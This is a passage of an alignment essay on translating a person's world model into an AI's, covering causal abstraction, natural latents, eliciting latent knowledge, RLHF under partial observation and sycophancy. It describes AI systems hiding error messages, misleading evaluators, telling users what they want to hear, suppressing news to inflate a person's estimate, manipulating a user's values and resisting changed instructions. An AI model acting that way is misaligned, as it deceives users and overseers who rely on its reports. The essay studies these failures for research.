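| Nothing added | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| No germs | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

On this measure the nothing-added reading fits about twice as well, and the AI filters. But the measure uses Edith's 3 points for purity as they stand, and the designer might have wanted to leave open whether they should count. If purity gets no weight, the two readings tie on the test of the whole chain.

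A designer who minimizes misfit may also be tempted to discard parts of the person's model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. To find out how the network did this, they wrote several simple causal models of the sum. Some kept the numbers separate, others added two of them first, and one added all three at once. They then replaced part of the network's internal activity with the activity it would have had on a different problem, and checked how often the network's answer changed as each causal model predicted.

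The single-step model matched perfectly at every layer of the network, but it doesn't show how the network does the sum. The more detailed models matched well at some layers and only partly at others. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between how faithful a model is and how much it explains. To manage it, they combined several models, using each for the problems it explained well and leaving the rest to a model with no intermediate steps.

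Edith's model also has a single-step version, which goes straight from treatment to illness and leaves out purity. With the correct risks, this version has no misfit, but an AI that used it would chlorinate her water, as in the last row of the first table. A low misfit is a good sign only if the model still includes the things she cares about.

### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language faced a version of the best-fit problem long before AI researchers did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considers an interpreter who has to work out what a stranger's sentences mean and what the stranger believes. The interpreter starts with neither, though knowing one would be enough to work out the other. Davidson has the interpreter follow the principle of charity, which means preferring meanings that make the speaker right wherever this is plausible. Choosing the map with the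 smallest misfit is a numerical form of charity, but it is cruder than Davidson's view because he left room for errors that an interpreter can explain.

Richard Grandy objected in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that charity can favor the wrong interpretation because it makes the speaker right. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter following charity would take Paul to be saying something true about the man in the garden. It makes far more sense to suppose that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has made an easy mistake. Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, which tells the interpreter to look for a pattern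 of beliefs, desires and circumstances as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. The interpreter would therefore sooner attribute an understandable mistake to a speaker than a true belief the speaker had no way of forming.

For Edith, the principle of humanity favors the nothing-added reading. Germs are invisible, and clear water from a familiar well looks safe, so her trust in it is understandable. On the no-germs reading, she must believe not only that the untouched well has no germs, which is understandable, but also that chlorinated water has them, which is odd. The first table of errors can't show this oddity because it lists only differences in risk, not how Edith might have formed her beliefs.

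But the principle of humanity is vague, and it depends on what the interpreter finds natural. A designer who can't imagine wanting untouched water for its own sake may find the no-germs reading more natural. The principle is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so Edith's behavior alone can't confirm it.

The designer can get better evidence by asking a question on which the readings differ, such as "If a chemical made the water perfectly safe, would you call it pure?" If Edith answers "safe, yes, but not pure", then "pure" refers to additives. Her answer still wouldn't settle whether the AI should filter or chlorinate, because it fits both the second and last rows of the first table, which differ over whether purity matters to her apart from health.

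### Three causes of misfit

If some misfit remains after the designer has settled what "pure" refers to, one possible cause is a false causal rule. On the no-germs reading, germ-free water has a risk of 0.02 whether the AI chlorinated it or filtered it, but Edith's figure is 0.05. Changing that one number removes all the misfit. Beckers and colleagues prove that if one coarse model fits the finer model exactly, and a second coarse model's predictions are always within $\alpha$ of the first's, then the second is an approximate abstraction of the finer model to within $\alpha$. On the no-germs reading, Edith's model is an exact one with a single figure wrong by 0.03.

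A variable may also be too coarse to have one effect, like total cholesterol. If "pure" means that nothing has been added, untouched water and filtered water are both pure, but untouched water has a risk of 0.30 and filtered water has a risk of 0.02. The single figure with the smallest worst-case error is 0.16, which is off by 0.14 for both. Edith's figure for impure water, by contrast, is false, because the only impure water available is chlorinated and has a risk of 0.02.

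To tell these causes apart, the designer can hold the person's variable fixed and vary the details underneath. If the outcome stays the same but differs from her prediction, her rule is false. If the outcome changes, her variable is too coarse. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the requirement that the outcome stay the same the abstract invariance condition. According to the paper, researchers usually assume the condition holds, although it is hard to check without the true model and probably fails when someone compresses data without regard to it. Everyday concepts compress a great deal of data, and nobody designed them to meet the condition.

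The variable may also be empty, meaning that nothing in the world corresponds to it. Suppose Edith's neighbor believes that people fall ill when the spirit of the well is angry. He puts the risk at 0.30 when the spirit is angry and 0.02 when it is calm. A designer who looks for the best fit will map "angry" to the presence of germs, and the misfit will be zero. The formal definition from Beckers and colleagues encourages this because it requires every state of the coarse model to be the translation of some state of the finer one, so "angry" has to stand for something.

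Stricter definitions of abstraction help only a little. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) point out in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that two models can agree exactly under interventions without indicating where each coarse variable is in the finer model. A constructive abstraction also requires each coarse variable to be computable from its own separate group of fine variables.

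Their simplest example also applies to the well. Suppose the AI records whether the water has an additive, and whether it has exactly one of germs or an additive. Together these two variables determine whether the water has germs, but neither represents germs on its own. To remove the germs while leaving the additives alone, the AI would have to set the second variable to match the first, whatever its value. Constructive abstraction rules out a map that places germs and additives in separate groups of these variables. But it allows the neighbor's spirit to be mapped if the AI has an ordinary variable for germs.

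The neighbor's other beliefs are more revealing. If he thinks that prayer calms the spirit, his model predicts fewer illnesses after prayer, while the AI's model predicts no change. As the designer tests more of his rules together, it becomes harder to find one thing in the world that behaves as the spirit should. With a narrow test and a flexible map, a variable that refers to nothing can appear to match something real. How the AI should help someone who values such a thing is a separate question.

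### Weighting the cases inside a coarse variable

If Edith keeps her word "pure" and it means nothing added, a designer may want to know the true effect of purity on illness. The answer depends on which pure water they have in mind. With a share $\alpha$ for water that has germs,

$$r_{\text{pure}} = 0.30\,\alpha + 0.02\,(1 - \alpha).$$

This share is 0.30 for untouched water from her well, 0.02 for filtered water, and 0.16 if the two count equally. The biology of germs gives no reason to prefer any of these shares, so the designer has to choose one.

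Xia and Bareinboim propose a way to choose. They treat setting the coarse variable as a random draw from the finer interventions it could stand for, and the lost detail as a hidden background variable. In their invented example, two cheap health insurance plans have claim approval rates of 90% and 10%, and a data scientist merges them by recording only that a plan is "cheap". One insurance company sells four of the better plan for every one of the worse, and another does the reverse. Weighted by these sales, a claim under a cheap plan has a 74% chance of approval at the first company and a 26% chance at the second.

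In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan it sells. In the coarse model, it affects approval even when the plan is held fixed as "cheap", because knowing the company makes some cheap plans more likely than others. The coarse model therefore needs a causal arrow that the detailed one doesn't have. Similarly, if some households with wells own a filter, their water with nothing added is usually safe, so owning a filter would seem to protect people even when the purity of their water is held fixed.

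Xia and Bareinboim also discuss other weights. The modeler could always assume the highest or the lowest probability, but they think hardly anyone who asks about a cheap plan means that. Equal weights make little sense if one case is much more common. Using the value that would have occurred without the intervention gives no answer when that value belongs to a different category, and usually nobody can observe it. They settle on weights that match how often each case occurs, given its causes. They prove that, with those weights and the full detailed model, their procedure gives a coarse model that matches the detailed one on every question in coarse terms, provided that an intervention in those terms is read as the corresponding lottery.

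That leaves open which cases to count for a person's beliefs. The designer could count only Edith's well, all the wells in her district, or all the water she has ever drunk. If about 11% of the water with nothing added that she has known had germs, the formula gives a risk of 0.05, which is what she believes. Her figure would then be a correct average that is wrong for this well. If only her well counts, she is wrong by 0.25. An AI can also change the shares by acting. Once it has filtered her water for a year, nearly all the water she drinks with nothing added will be safe.

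Beckers and colleagues also allow for weights of this kind. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to reach that average by overheating one corner and leaving the rest freezing. If they know the heater has a fan, they have reason to think an even temperature is much more likely, so Beckers and colleagues' measure can give the bizarre cases little weight. This depends on the user knowing how the heater works, but Edith doesn't know what the AI will do when she asks for pure water. It may have ways of providing it that nobody in her village has used.

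No set of weights would lead to the best choice using Edith's own variables. Suppose the designer corrects her figures with equal weights, so that the risk is 0.16 for pure water and 0.02 for impure water. Leaving the water alone then scores 11.4, chlorinating 9.8 and filtering 9.4. Other weights change the scores for leaving it alone and filtering, but leaving it alone always scores highest. It stays 2 points above filtering, because both give pure water and differ in her model only by the 2 points for noise, and at least 0.2 above chlorinating. Yet on the same reading of "pure", filtering is best according to the AI's own model. Edith would need to divide pure water into safe and unsafe kinds for her model to give that answer.

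The AI doesn't need the weights to apply the transfer rule to its own actions, because it knows which kind of water each action produces. The weights are needed when the designer starts from the person's model, with an instruction such as "keep the water pure" or a plan to repair her model in her own vocabulary. Lorenz and Tull make a related distinction between upward abstractions, which translate concrete interventions in the finer model into coarse ones, and downward abstractions, which start from the questions that can be expressed in the coarse model. They note that one coarse intervention can typically be achieved by many different fine ones.

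### Natural latents when the person is mistaken

A way to fix what "pure" refers to without relying on Edith's beliefs about illness would help, and *Natural Latents*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, offers a partial one. It responds to a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, that two models can make the same predictions and still have quite different internal structures. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions in its theorem as a way to connect the internals of a neural network's model to those of a human's.

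The theorem concerns at least two things that both agents can observe. These things must be independent of each other once the value of the first agent's latent variable is known, and an observer must be able to work out that value from any one of them alone. The color of a bicycle roughly meets the second condition, because any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both. Separate parts of the gas have the same temperature, and once an observer knows it, learning the detailed state of one part gives no further information about another.

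If a variable meets both conditions, any latent variable the other agent uses to explain the same observations must determine it. If the variable explains the dependence but can't be worked out from each observation alone, there is no such guarantee. The other agent could use either the first or the second observation itself as its latent variable, since either one trivially accounts for the dependence between the two. The variable is determined whichever observation the agent uses only if it can be worked out from each one alone.

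The theorem requires the two agents to agree only on the probabilities of the observations it uses, so Edith may be wrong about many other things. Suppose she and the AI are both certain that chlorinated water smells of chlorine and other water does not. They take two cups from one bucket. The smell of either cup shows whether the bucket contains chlorine, and once they know that, the other cup's smell adds no information. The presence of chlorine is then a natural latent, so it must have a counterpart in the AI's model, whatever Edith believes about illness.

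The theorem doesn't give the same guarantee for purity as the hidden cause of illness, though a good translation of "pure" in this sense may still exist. If two people drink from the untouched well, Edith expects each to fall ill with probability 0.05, and the AI expects 0.30, so they disagree about the observations that the theorem would use. One person's health is also a poor guide to the water, since most people who drink the germs stay well.

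Smaller errors can cause trouble too. The results still hold under small violations of the two conditions on the latent variable, though the translation becomes accordingly looser. But according to a reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, they can fail under small violations of the assumption about agreement. A version based on Solomonoff induction, which favors hypotheses that short computer programs can generate, is described there as more robust. Another participant notes that people often care about things that ordinary observations come nowhere near settling. For example, no pair of observations is likely to reveal whether Wentworth's long-lost friend is happy.

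For Edith's word "pure", this suggests starting with the observations that she and the AI predict alike, such as how treated water smells and which buckets she calls pure. If these tie "pure" to additives, the designer can keep that meaning fixed when the predictions about illness disagree. The 0.25 at the untouched well then counts against her beliefs, and the designer can't remove it by redefining her word.

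## Keeping the person's own model as the target

Once the map is settled, the designer has a list of the person's errors and must decide what to do about them. The simplest policy is to leave the errors uncorrected and serve her using the model she already has. But "keeping her model" can mean two different things.

An AI could keep both her concepts and her predictions. It would then judge an action $a$ by how well she expects it to turn out, or by how well she thinks it turned out once she has seen the results. Or it could keep her concepts and supply the predictions itself. With $H$ for her model and $A$ for the AI's, the two scores are

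$$\mathbb{E}_H[\,U_{\text{person}} \mid a\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_A[\,U_{\text{person}}(\tau(x)) \mid a\,].$$

The score on the left is her own estimate, and the one on the right is the transfer rule averaged over the states $x$ that the AI thinks might follow. At Edith's well, an AI that uses her estimate leaves the germs in the water, while one that keeps only her meaning of "pure" filters them out.

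### The case for fidelity

Ruth came to care about light dinners by cooking them and by watching her father get out of breath on the stairs. A designer who restates her wish in terms of insulin levels may drop part of what she cares about without noticing. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" outside his model a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

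A person can also check an AI that works in her terms. Ruth can open the box and see whether the dinner is the kind she asked for. If the AI chose by a measure she had never heard of, she couldn't tell a good choice from a bad one, or notice that the AI had misread her values.

Using the person's own model also keeps the AI from substituting other people's ideas of a better one, which change over time. When doctors still blamed total cholesterol for heart disease, a designer who corrected patients' beliefs to match would have replaced some patients' old errors with new ones.

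These reasons support keeping Ruth's concepts more than her predictions. Her wish for light dinners doesn't depend on the salad having 300 calories, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that the AI knew the true figure and used hers. Checking works only for what she can see, and she can't see calories. The worry about other people's models counts against letting the AI predict, because its view of the facts then replaces hers. But Ruth already defers to estimates she thinks are better than her own. She trusts the bathroom scale over her impression of her father's waistline, and if she trusts the AI in the same way, it isn't forcing someone else's model on her. Edith has never thought about germs and may have no such trust, so the worry is more serious for her.

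### The killings that go unreported

Wentworth's example of the mass graves shows what can go wrong when an AI optimizes for a person's estimates. To use invented numbers, suppose that a massacre will take place in a remote region unless the AI prevents it, and that the person has a 50% chance of reading about it. A massacre is worth −100 points to her. If she reads nothing, she thinks there is a 1% chance that one happened, so her estimate is −1. She would lose 5 points in other things she values if the AI prevented the killings, or 1 point if it kept them out of the news.

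| Action | Her estimate afterwards | True value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −50.5 | −100 |
| Prevent the killings | −6 | −5 |
| Suppress the reports | −2 | −101 |

An AI that serves her estimate suppresses the reports. Being more suspicious wouldn't help her. If silence in the news left her thinking a massacre was 20% likely, suppression would still score higher than prevention (−21 versus −25), because she sees the same silence either way. She needs evidence that differs between prevention and suppression, such as a leak from the censor's office.

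This result depends on asking for her estimate after the event. If the AI described each action to her first, she would reject censorship, since even in her own model hiding a massacre doesn't undo it. But then the AI would be relying on her to foresee the effects of its actions, and "open a press office in the capital" might sound harmless to her.

The ratings that developers collect are mostly judgments after the event.

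### Evaluators who miss things

The standard way to train an AI on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF optimizes when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Write $\xi$ for the full record of the AI's behavior, $G(\xi)$ for its true value, $o(\xi)$ for what the evaluator sees and $B$ for her beliefs about what happened, given what she saw. RLHF then favors behavior with a high value of

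$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\xi))}\,[\,G(\xi')\,],$$

which is her estimate of how well things went.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the best behavior by this score isn't truly the best, it has at least one of two faults compared with truly optimal behavior that RLHF would pass over. In what they call deceptive inflation, it looks better while making the evaluator overestimate the AI's work more. In overjustification, it sacrifices real value to stop her underestimating the work. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

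In one of their small simulations, an AI installs graphics software and can hide error messages from the log. When the simulated evaluator saw no message and thought it equally likely that the AI had hidden a failure or never tried, the AI learned to hide its errors. When she instead thought a hidden failure was 90% likely, the AI stopped hiding errors but attempted an installation it should have skipped. Suspicion changes the AI's behavior here because an open attempt leaves something in the log, whereas preventing a massacre leaves no trace in the news.

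Telling the learner what the evaluator believed produced the best behavior in three of four simulated settings, though in one of the three this was luck. Lang and Forré later developed this remedy. The gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ also closes if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves, but nobody meets those conditions. The simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show how often the faults occur in practice.

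Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an experiment with real people. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had people judge the output from before and after RLHF. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted more of the wrong output afterwards:

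| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become better at satisfying the checks that people made. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set.

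Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being correct, and this comparison is the most useful part of the study for choosing a target. Those models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was rewarding what looks right, rather than the training method. However, the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. The programming reward also only imitated human judgment, after a pilot study found that people relied on a few simple tests.

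### Agreement with mistaken users

Sycophancy, in the sense that matters here, is an AI's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. It can look like fidelity to the user's model, and RLHF can encourage it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of this training. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, the new probabilities are

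$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns a reward of 1 while correction earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to about 54%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to less than 3%. So a small bias in the reward changes the model's behavior most when it was already split between agreeing and correcting.

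To see how common such a bias is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user suggests something false. Publicly available reward models, which predict human ratings, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. Ratings therefore often favor the truth, but an AI trained to maximize them still learns to repeat many errors. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, so this can happen even if raters don't like flattery.

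Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give evidence that sycophantic models put too much weight on claims in general, rather than aiming at the user's approval. They added false claims to factual questions for four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference.

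The models that adopted fewer of users' suggestions also adopted fewer from credible sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence for a targeted fix. Disabling a few components that carry the user's stated opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But a model can keep its accuracy and still accept fewer good corrections.

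If an AI tells Ruth that salad is light, it may be trying to match her estimate, or it may be trying to predict the calories and treating her opinion as strong evidence. Changing the target would fix only the first problem.

Sycophancy also affects the beliefs of the people who receive it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider someone who tells an AI her hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If she takes them for a fair sample, she becomes more confident, though the examples carry no new information about whether she is right. Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9%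 of those who used an unmodified chatbot found it, and 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The confirming chatbot was also instructed to show only sequences that fit the real rule, so an AI can entrench a person's error without telling her anything false.

People may give high ratings to the AI that does this to them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people talked to an AI about a real quarrel from their past. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI's answers 9% higher in quality. Nobody could say who had been right in these quarrels, but a companion experiment found the same pattern with written dilemmas in which most people thought the asker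 was wrong.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar gap between ratings and accuracy, with less sign of harm. The study tested one chatbot with four sets of instructions. In a benchmark where a user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%. When 200 people discussed policy with the chatbot, they found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one, and there was no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. The topics, such as a four-day working week, were matters of opinion, so the study can't show whether people kept factual errors that a more accurate AI would have corrected.

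Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. A user's rating of one conversation may therefore be a poor guide even to what she thinks she wants. If her own model includes the wish to be told the truth, an AI that serves her momentary approval isn't being faithful to that model.

### Answering in the person's terms

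In theory, an AI that uses the person's concepts but its own predictions avoids the trouble with censorship, because it counts a massacre as a massacre whether or not she hears of it. To build such an AI, the designer has to get it to report what it knows in her terms. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. The designer trains a second component, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

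The intended reporter is a direct translator, which finds whatever in the AI's state corresponds to the diamond and answers accordingly. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report it as still there.

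The two give the same answers to every question people can answer correctly from the video, so ordinary training examples don't distinguish them. Where the labelers made mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. Lang and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who could ask an AI about the things she cares about would be much closer to seeing everything, but in 2024 they still described the problem as unsolved.

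A working direct translator would compute the abstraction map on demand. Ruth would ask for the calories in tonight's salad and hear 610. She couldn't confirm the figure by looking at the plate, so she would give up some of the checking that fidelity was supposed to protect.

A correct answer can still mislead Edith. Suppose she asks only whether the untouched water is pure. The translator should say yes, because the water is pure in her sense of the word, and she will conclude that it is safe. She would do better to ask whether the water will make her ill, but she would need to know which of her beliefs to doubt. The AI can avoid misleading her by applying the transfer rule to the whole outcome, including illness, but then it has to make the choice for her.

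Direct translation also fails when the person's terms don't fit the facts. Suppose a restaurant starts frying with a fat that the body can't absorb. The dish contains 600 calories, but Ruth's father will absorb only 250. Ruth has always used "calories" for both the energy in the food and the energy her father gets from it, because until now she had no reason to separate them. "600" and "250" are equally faithful to how she has used the word, so the question of how many calories the dish has lacks a clear answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concentrate on questions that have one, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

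The translator could give both figures and explain the difference. That would probably be the most helpful answer, but it would leave Ruth with two concepts instead of one, so the AI would no longer be keeping her model as it was. If her term refers to nothing, as with the happiness of ghosts, the translator has no figures to choose between.

### Serving the person as they are now

So far the person's model has stayed fixed while the AI works, but an AI can also change it. Suppose Ruth gives 10 points to her father reaching a healthy weight, and the AI has a 40% chance of getting him there. It could instead persuade her to give those 10 points to him enjoying his dinner, which it has a 95% chance of achieving. If the AI scores outcomes by the values she ends up with, persuading her is worth an expected 9.5 points, while helping her father reach a healthy weight is worth only 4.

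Alignment researchers have discussed having the AI always serve the person as she is at this moment, or as she was an instant ago, so that nothing it is about to do can change the standard. If Ruth's father has a 10% chance of reaching a healthy weight without help, persuasion is worth 1 point by her present values, so the AI works on the diet instead.

The drawback is that the target changes whenever Ruth changes her mind. In January the AI pays for a six-month meal plan. By March Ruth has decided that enjoyment matters more, so the AI cancels the plan. In May a doctor alarms her, and the AI restarts it. The AI is only as inconsistent as Ruth is, but it may be able to do far more than she could between changes of mind. A designer could avoid the reversals by fixing the target when Ruth switches the AI on. But the AI would then keep pursuing values she had given up, and it might resist her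 attempts to change its instructions.

Serving Ruth's present values doesn't rule out all manipulation either. If the AI foresees that a long talk with her father would make her relax about his weight, her present values may favor keeping them apart. Among those values, only a wish to stay open to changing her mind counts against separating them.

The rule also does nothing about Ruth's errors. Telling her that the salad has 610 calories changes her model, and so does flattering her out of her worries. If an AI serves her as she is now, it has a reason to tell her about the salad only when this would help her get something she already wants, or when she already wants to know.

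## Correcting the person's factual errors only

An AI that serves Ruth according to her current world model may leave her mistaken about salad for years. Most people would want such a mistake corrected. Using her world model with only its factual errors corrected is a modest way to do that.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a case in which correcting a factual error seems plainly right. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, so he takes it to the park. But Doggo is a simple, unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens, so the trip doesn't make it happy. If Alfred knew what Doggo was, he would stop caring about it in this way. Carlsmith also mentions someone who drinks a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. An AI that poured the petrol would be following that person's model faithfully, but it wouldn't be helping them.

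Alfred's case is easy because correcting his error doesn't change his value. He can go on wanting puppies to be happy, and spend his afternoons with a real one. Carlsmith thinks such cases are rarer than they look. He gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes might be in error, and regards Alfred's as basically the only straightforward mistake about means. Denny, for instance, knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation. He is inclined to buy a grand piano instead, but would change his mind if he imagined those lives more vividly. Denny has no false belief to correct, so an AI that used his corrected model would help him buy the piano. It would do otherwise only if it idealized his model more fully.

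### Overwriting and updating

A designer can correct a false belief by replacing it with the AI model's prediction, translated through the abstraction map. Ruth's figure for salad, for example, goes from 300 calories to 610. If each of her variables has a single effect, an AI with the corrected model makes the same choices as one that uses the transfer rule. Unlike the transfer rule, the corrected model is something Ruth could read and dispute. When a variable is too coarse, as with Edith's "pure" water, no single replacement figure is correct.

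The designer can instead give the AI's evidence to the person's own prior, meaning the probabilities she held before she saw the evidence, and let the prior update. Suppose a laboratory test always detects germs when they are present and gives a false alarm for one clean sample in 1,000. A positive result is then 1,000 times likelier if Edith's well has germs than if it doesn't. With $G$ for germs and $e$ for the result, Bayes' rule gives

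$$\frac{P(G \mid e)}{P(\neg G \mid e)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)} \times \frac{P(e \mid G)}{P(e \mid \neg G)}.$$

If Edith's prior for germs is 1%, her odds are 1 to 99. The test multiplies them by 1,000, giving odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If her prior is zero, multiplying her odds leaves them at zero, however strong the evidence is.

Suppose she keeps her old figures for the risk of illness if there are no germs and accepts the AI's figures if there are. "Pure" still means that nothing has been added. At a 91% probability of germs, the untouched water carries a risk of illness of about 0.28. Leaving it alone scores 10.2, chlorinating it 9.5 and filtering it 10.8, so she would want the filter. Filtering beats leaving the water alone once her probability of germs passes about 71%.

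| Edith's prior for germs | After the test | Her best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Leave |
| 0.01% | 9% | Leave |
| 1% | 91% | Filter |
| 10% | 99% | Filter |

Overwriting her rules leads to the filter in every row, because it ignores her prior.

People are rarely completely certain that a surprising claim is false, but a designer can accidentally build that certainty into an AI's model of them. Halpern and Piermont's theorem recovers Ruth's causal rules only if she is certain of them. An AI that used those rules as her prior would assign zero probability to the salad having 610 calories, and would keep it at zero whatever the laboratory found.

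Edith's case is different because she has never thought about germs. Her model has no variable for them, so there is no prior to recover, not even a prior of zero. The designer has to add the variable and choose a starting probability. They might base it on how she has treated other claims about invisible causes of illness, but they would be estimating an opinion she doesn't yet have.

### Why an AI might need the person's prior

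In the comments under *The Pointers Problem*, one reader argued that an AI should learn a person's prior as well as her values. The argument assumes that she reasons perfectly, so she judges the best plan to be the one with the highest expected utility under her own probabilities. An AI that uses its own probabilities instead may choose a different plan. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she sees no reason to agree, she can't trust its plans, even if it has learned her utility function exactly. If she does have reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from her prior will trust it too, so she loses nothing by having it use her prior.

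How much Edith's prior matters depends on how much she trusts the source of the evidence. The earlier calculation assumed that the laboratory was honest. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it reports germs whatever is in the water. A positive result is then only about 20 times as likely if there are germs as if there are none. Her probability that the water has germs rises from 1% to about 17%, so an AI that updated from her prior would leave the well alone.

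If the laboratory is honest, her suspicion leaves her 0.8 points worse off, given the true risks, which is the difference between filtering the water and leaving it unfiltered. But her suspicion may spare her a pointless treatment if the laboratory is wrong.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the person reasons perfectly. A person may distrust all laboratories because of something she once misread, and an AI that used her prior would inherit that distrust. The reader who made the argument accepted that actual human beliefs are too irrational to use, and proposed using the prior that people would endorse on reflection. That requires much more than removing factual errors.

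A prior is also harder to infer than a belief. It determines how Edith would respond to every piece of evidence, so an observer has to see how much her beliefs change when she hears news. Even then, her reaction may reflect her wishes, as when someone dismisses a warning because acting on it would be a nuisance. Overwriting avoids these problems, and it is reasonable for a belief like Ruth's, since she already accepts nutritionists' figures. If the person rejects the source, updating at least reveals the disagreement before the AI acts.

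### Can facts change while values stay fixed?

Both methods assume that the designer can change a person's beliefs without changing her values. Carlsmith describes an agent for which this would be easy, a robot called Clippy that maximizes paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into a "utility function slot". They could give Clippy any amount of knowledge without changing the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together. Alfred's case looks simple partly because the story states his value explicitly.

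The mixing can make a purely factual correction fail, as Edith's preferences show. In the example so far, she believes that impure water carries a risk of 0.30, and she gives purity 3 points for its own sake. Suppose instead that she believes the risk is 0.60 and gives purity no points for its own sake.

| What Edith believes and wants | Leave | Chlorinate | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.30 if impure, purity worth 3 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
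| Risk 0.60 if impure, purity worth 0 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

In both rows, leaving the water alone is 2 points better than filtering it and 5.5 better than chlorinating it, so the two Ediths would make the same choices among the three options and feel equally strongly about them. But once the designer puts in the true risks, the AI should filter the water for the Edith who values purity and chlorinate it for the one who doesn't. A designer who corrects only the facts therefore can't tell what the AI should do without knowing how much of Edith's dislike of chlorine came from her factual beliefs.

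The designer can ask Edith, "If chlorinated water were perfectly safe, would you still mind drinking it?" If she says yes, purity probably matters to her apart from health. But people don't always know the answer. When Edith says that chlorine is bad for you, she may be estimating a risk or expressing disgust, and she has never needed to decide which.

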